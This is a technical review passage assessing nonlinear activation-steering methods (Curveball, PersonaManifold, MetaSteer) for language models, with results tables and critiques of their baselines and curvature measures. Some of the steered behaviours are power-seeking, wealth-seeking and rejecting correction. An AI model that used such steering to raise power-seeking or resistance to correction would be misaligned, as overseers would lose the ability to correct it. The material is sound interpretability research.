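Nobody knows the right curve for a behavior such as power-seeking. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn it from the activations. The method relies on a change of coordinates, which can make a curve straight. For example, the squares of the two coordinates of any point on the unit circle add up to 1, so plotting the squares turns the quarter circle from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ into a straight line. The middle of that line is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and taking square roots gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which is back on the circle.

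Curveball uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation among such powers and products without listing them all. It describes each activation by its position on 20 of these axes, adds the difference of means in those coordinates, and estimates which activation would have the new position. It then adds back whatever the 20 axes left out.

Raval and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, using two groups of points on a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. They increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere. Straight steering and Curveball performed similarly at low curvature. At high curvature, straight steering pushed points far off the sphere, while Curveball kept them about three times closer to it.

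Part of this advantage comes from the setup. The sphere's radius shrank from 100 to 0.5, but the range of steering strengths stayed the same. At the highest curvature, a straight push could be 40 times as long as the radius, which would be too far for any shape. Curveball largely avoided this problem because, in the artificial test, it estimated each new point as a weighted average of training points. A fairer test would have scaled the straight push to the size of the sphere.

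The results in language models are mixed. For the first four behaviors, the table shows the largest change in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. For the others, it shows the change in a language model's rating, out of 100, of the trait in free text.

| Behavior | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
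| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Humor | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball did better than straight steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five, and tied in one. In Llama, straight steering was better for three of the four free-text traits, and by a wide margin for rudeness.

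The largest gains came on multiple-choice questions in Phi, where straight steering barely worked, so they may reflect a weak baseline. Both methods multiply a vector of length 1 by a chosen strength, but the same strength is a different-sized push in each space, so the range of strengths tested could suit one method and not the other. Raval and colleagues also searched over many kernel settings for each model and behavior, although they chose the settings that reconstructed activations best, not those that steered best. A more informative baseline would be Curveball with its polynomial degree set to 1, which makes the path straight and leaves the rest of the method the same.

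Curveball also needs more computation and data. For every token, it compares the current activation with all the stored training activations, and Raval and colleagues generated thousands of examples per behavior. Braun needed only about 150 pairs to get a stable difference of means for most datasets.

### Does each region need its own direction?

Raval and colleagues argue that Curveball works because different regions of activation space need different directions. To show this, they clustered the Llama activations for answers that reject correction and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These local vectors pointed well away from the global one and fell into distinct groups. Curveball's steps also varied in direction and length from one activation to another.

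The answer letters could produce the same pattern. Raval and colleagues shuffled the options, so the answer showing the behavior was sometimes A and sometimes B. Suppose the first coordinate represents the behavior, and the second is 1 for A and −1 for B. If the answer without the behavior is A, the pair's difference is:

$$(1, -1) - (0, 1) = (1, -2)$$

If it is B, the difference is $(1, 2)$. Clustering the answers that lack the behavior would separate A from B and give two local directions, each 63 degrees from the global direction $(1, 0)$, even though the behavior has the same direction everywhere. The clusters were also clearer for the multiple-choice behaviors than for the free-text traits, which fits this. Repeating the analysis separately for each letter would test this explanation.

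The example is also awkward, because accepting correction is the only multiple-choice behavior for which straight steering worked better in Llama. Evidently, a curved method doesn't always steer better when local directions vary.

Raval and colleagues suggest a different check, comparing the length of Curveball's step with the distance between the two activations in each pair. The rank correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for the three multiple-choice behaviors where Curveball steered better in Llama, −0.42 for accepting correction, and close to zero for most of the free-text traits. This pattern fits the Llama results well, but it is based on eight behaviors in one model.

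### Measuring curvature in advance

A more direct diagnostic is the distance along the curve divided by the straight-line distance. This ratio is 1 on a flat surface, 1.11 for a quarter circle and 1.57 for a half circle. If curvature is the problem, following the curve should help most where the ratio is high.

Curvature is hard to measure. Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. They then divided a curved distance by a straight one, but they measured the curved distance by how far the reconstructed activation moved and the straight distance between the compressed numbers. If a network's reconstruction doubled every number, the ratio would be 2 even though nothing curved. So although their ratios differ from 1 for all four behaviors they examined, this doesn't show that the activations are curved.

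Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, used a ratio of this kind to predict when a curved path would help. They collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and linked each persona to its nearest neighbors. To move from one persona to another, they found the shortest route through these links and smoothed it. They counted a step as longer if it went in a direction along which nearby personas rarely differ.

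They then steered the models to 10 intermediate points between pairs of personas and held conversations at each. All the methods performed about equally well for pairs with low ratios, but for pairs with high ratios the curved path was clearly better in all three models. The table shows, for Llama, how consistent the replies were at each point and how often personality scores moved in the right direction from one point to the next.

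| Path between personas with a high ratio | Consistency of replies | Steps in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Arc that keeps the vector's length steady | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Route through neighbors, all directions equal | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Full method | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Full method with a fixed steering strength | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Human raters also found the full method's conversations more natural, scoring them 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41 for the straight line.

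The arc fixes the shrinking seen in the circle example, but it barely helped. Going through neighboring personas gave about half of the gain, and most of the rest came with treating some directions as longer than others. This last change doesn't require curvature, because a flat space can also vary more in some directions than in others.

The route through neighbors doesn't clearly show curvature either. If personas form clusters with empty space between them, a straight line can cross a gap even in a flat space, so passing through real personas would help even without curvature. The ratio could also be high without curvature, because a route that hops between 2,000 points in roughly 20 dimensions will zigzag, which makes it longer than a straight line. The weighting of directions also changes the route's length. Running the same procedure on random points from a flat space with the same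 variances would show how large the ratio gets without any curve.

Xu and colleagues recommend their method when the ratio is above 1.2, as it was for about 60% of random pairs. The threshold may still be useful, since it identifies pairs for which a straight line works badly, whatever the reason. The method adds only about 15 minutes of computation per model and less than a millisecond to find each route. But it needs a known persona at each end, and many uses of steering have only a starting point and a direction. Signal-to-noise and directional agreement predict how well one vector will steer, but they don't test for curvature, so they can't replace this ratio.

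### Letting the prompt determine the edit

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, made no assumption about the shape of a concept. They added a small trained matrix to each of the four matrices $W$ that attention uses in every layer:

$$\tilde{W} = W + \lambda A B^{\top}$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ stay fixed after training, but their effect on the activations depends on the text, because attention does. Jafari and colleagues trained the matrices once per model on pairs of better and worse responses covering many concepts. At test time, the model receives a new concept together with the instruction.

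On AxBench, which tests whether models can work a given concept into their answers, MetaSteer beat ordinary prompting in all six models. The combined score out of 2 rose from 0.97 to 1.62 in the smallest Llama model, but only from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3-4B. However, five of the six models followed the original instruction less well. On a benchmark of personality traits, MetaSteer did better than prompting in three models and worse in three, always by a small margin.

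The AxBench scores compare MetaSteer with prompting, so they don't show whether a prompt-dependent edit steers better than a fixed vector. MetaSteer also has trained parameters in every layer and learned from a large set of preferences, advantages that a difference-of-means vector lacks. Fine-tuning a model to follow requests about style might produce much of the same gain, regardless of the concepts' geometry.

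Jafari and colleagues compared the average change that MetaSteer makes to the activations with the difference of means, for 150 concepts that Fan and colleagues had used. The two matched best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format. They matched less well for concepts such as how to frame an argument, where the right change depends more on the text. One would expect this if some concepts have a single direction and others don't. But as Jafari and colleagues point out, a mismatch with the difference of means doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

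The missing comparison is between MetaSteer and a fixed vector for each concept, trained on the same preference pairs and tuned as carefully. If the fixed vector did as well as MetaSteer at changing the language but much worse at framing an argument, MetaSteer's gain would come from letting the edit depend on the prompt. If it did about as well at both, the training data would more likely explain the gain.
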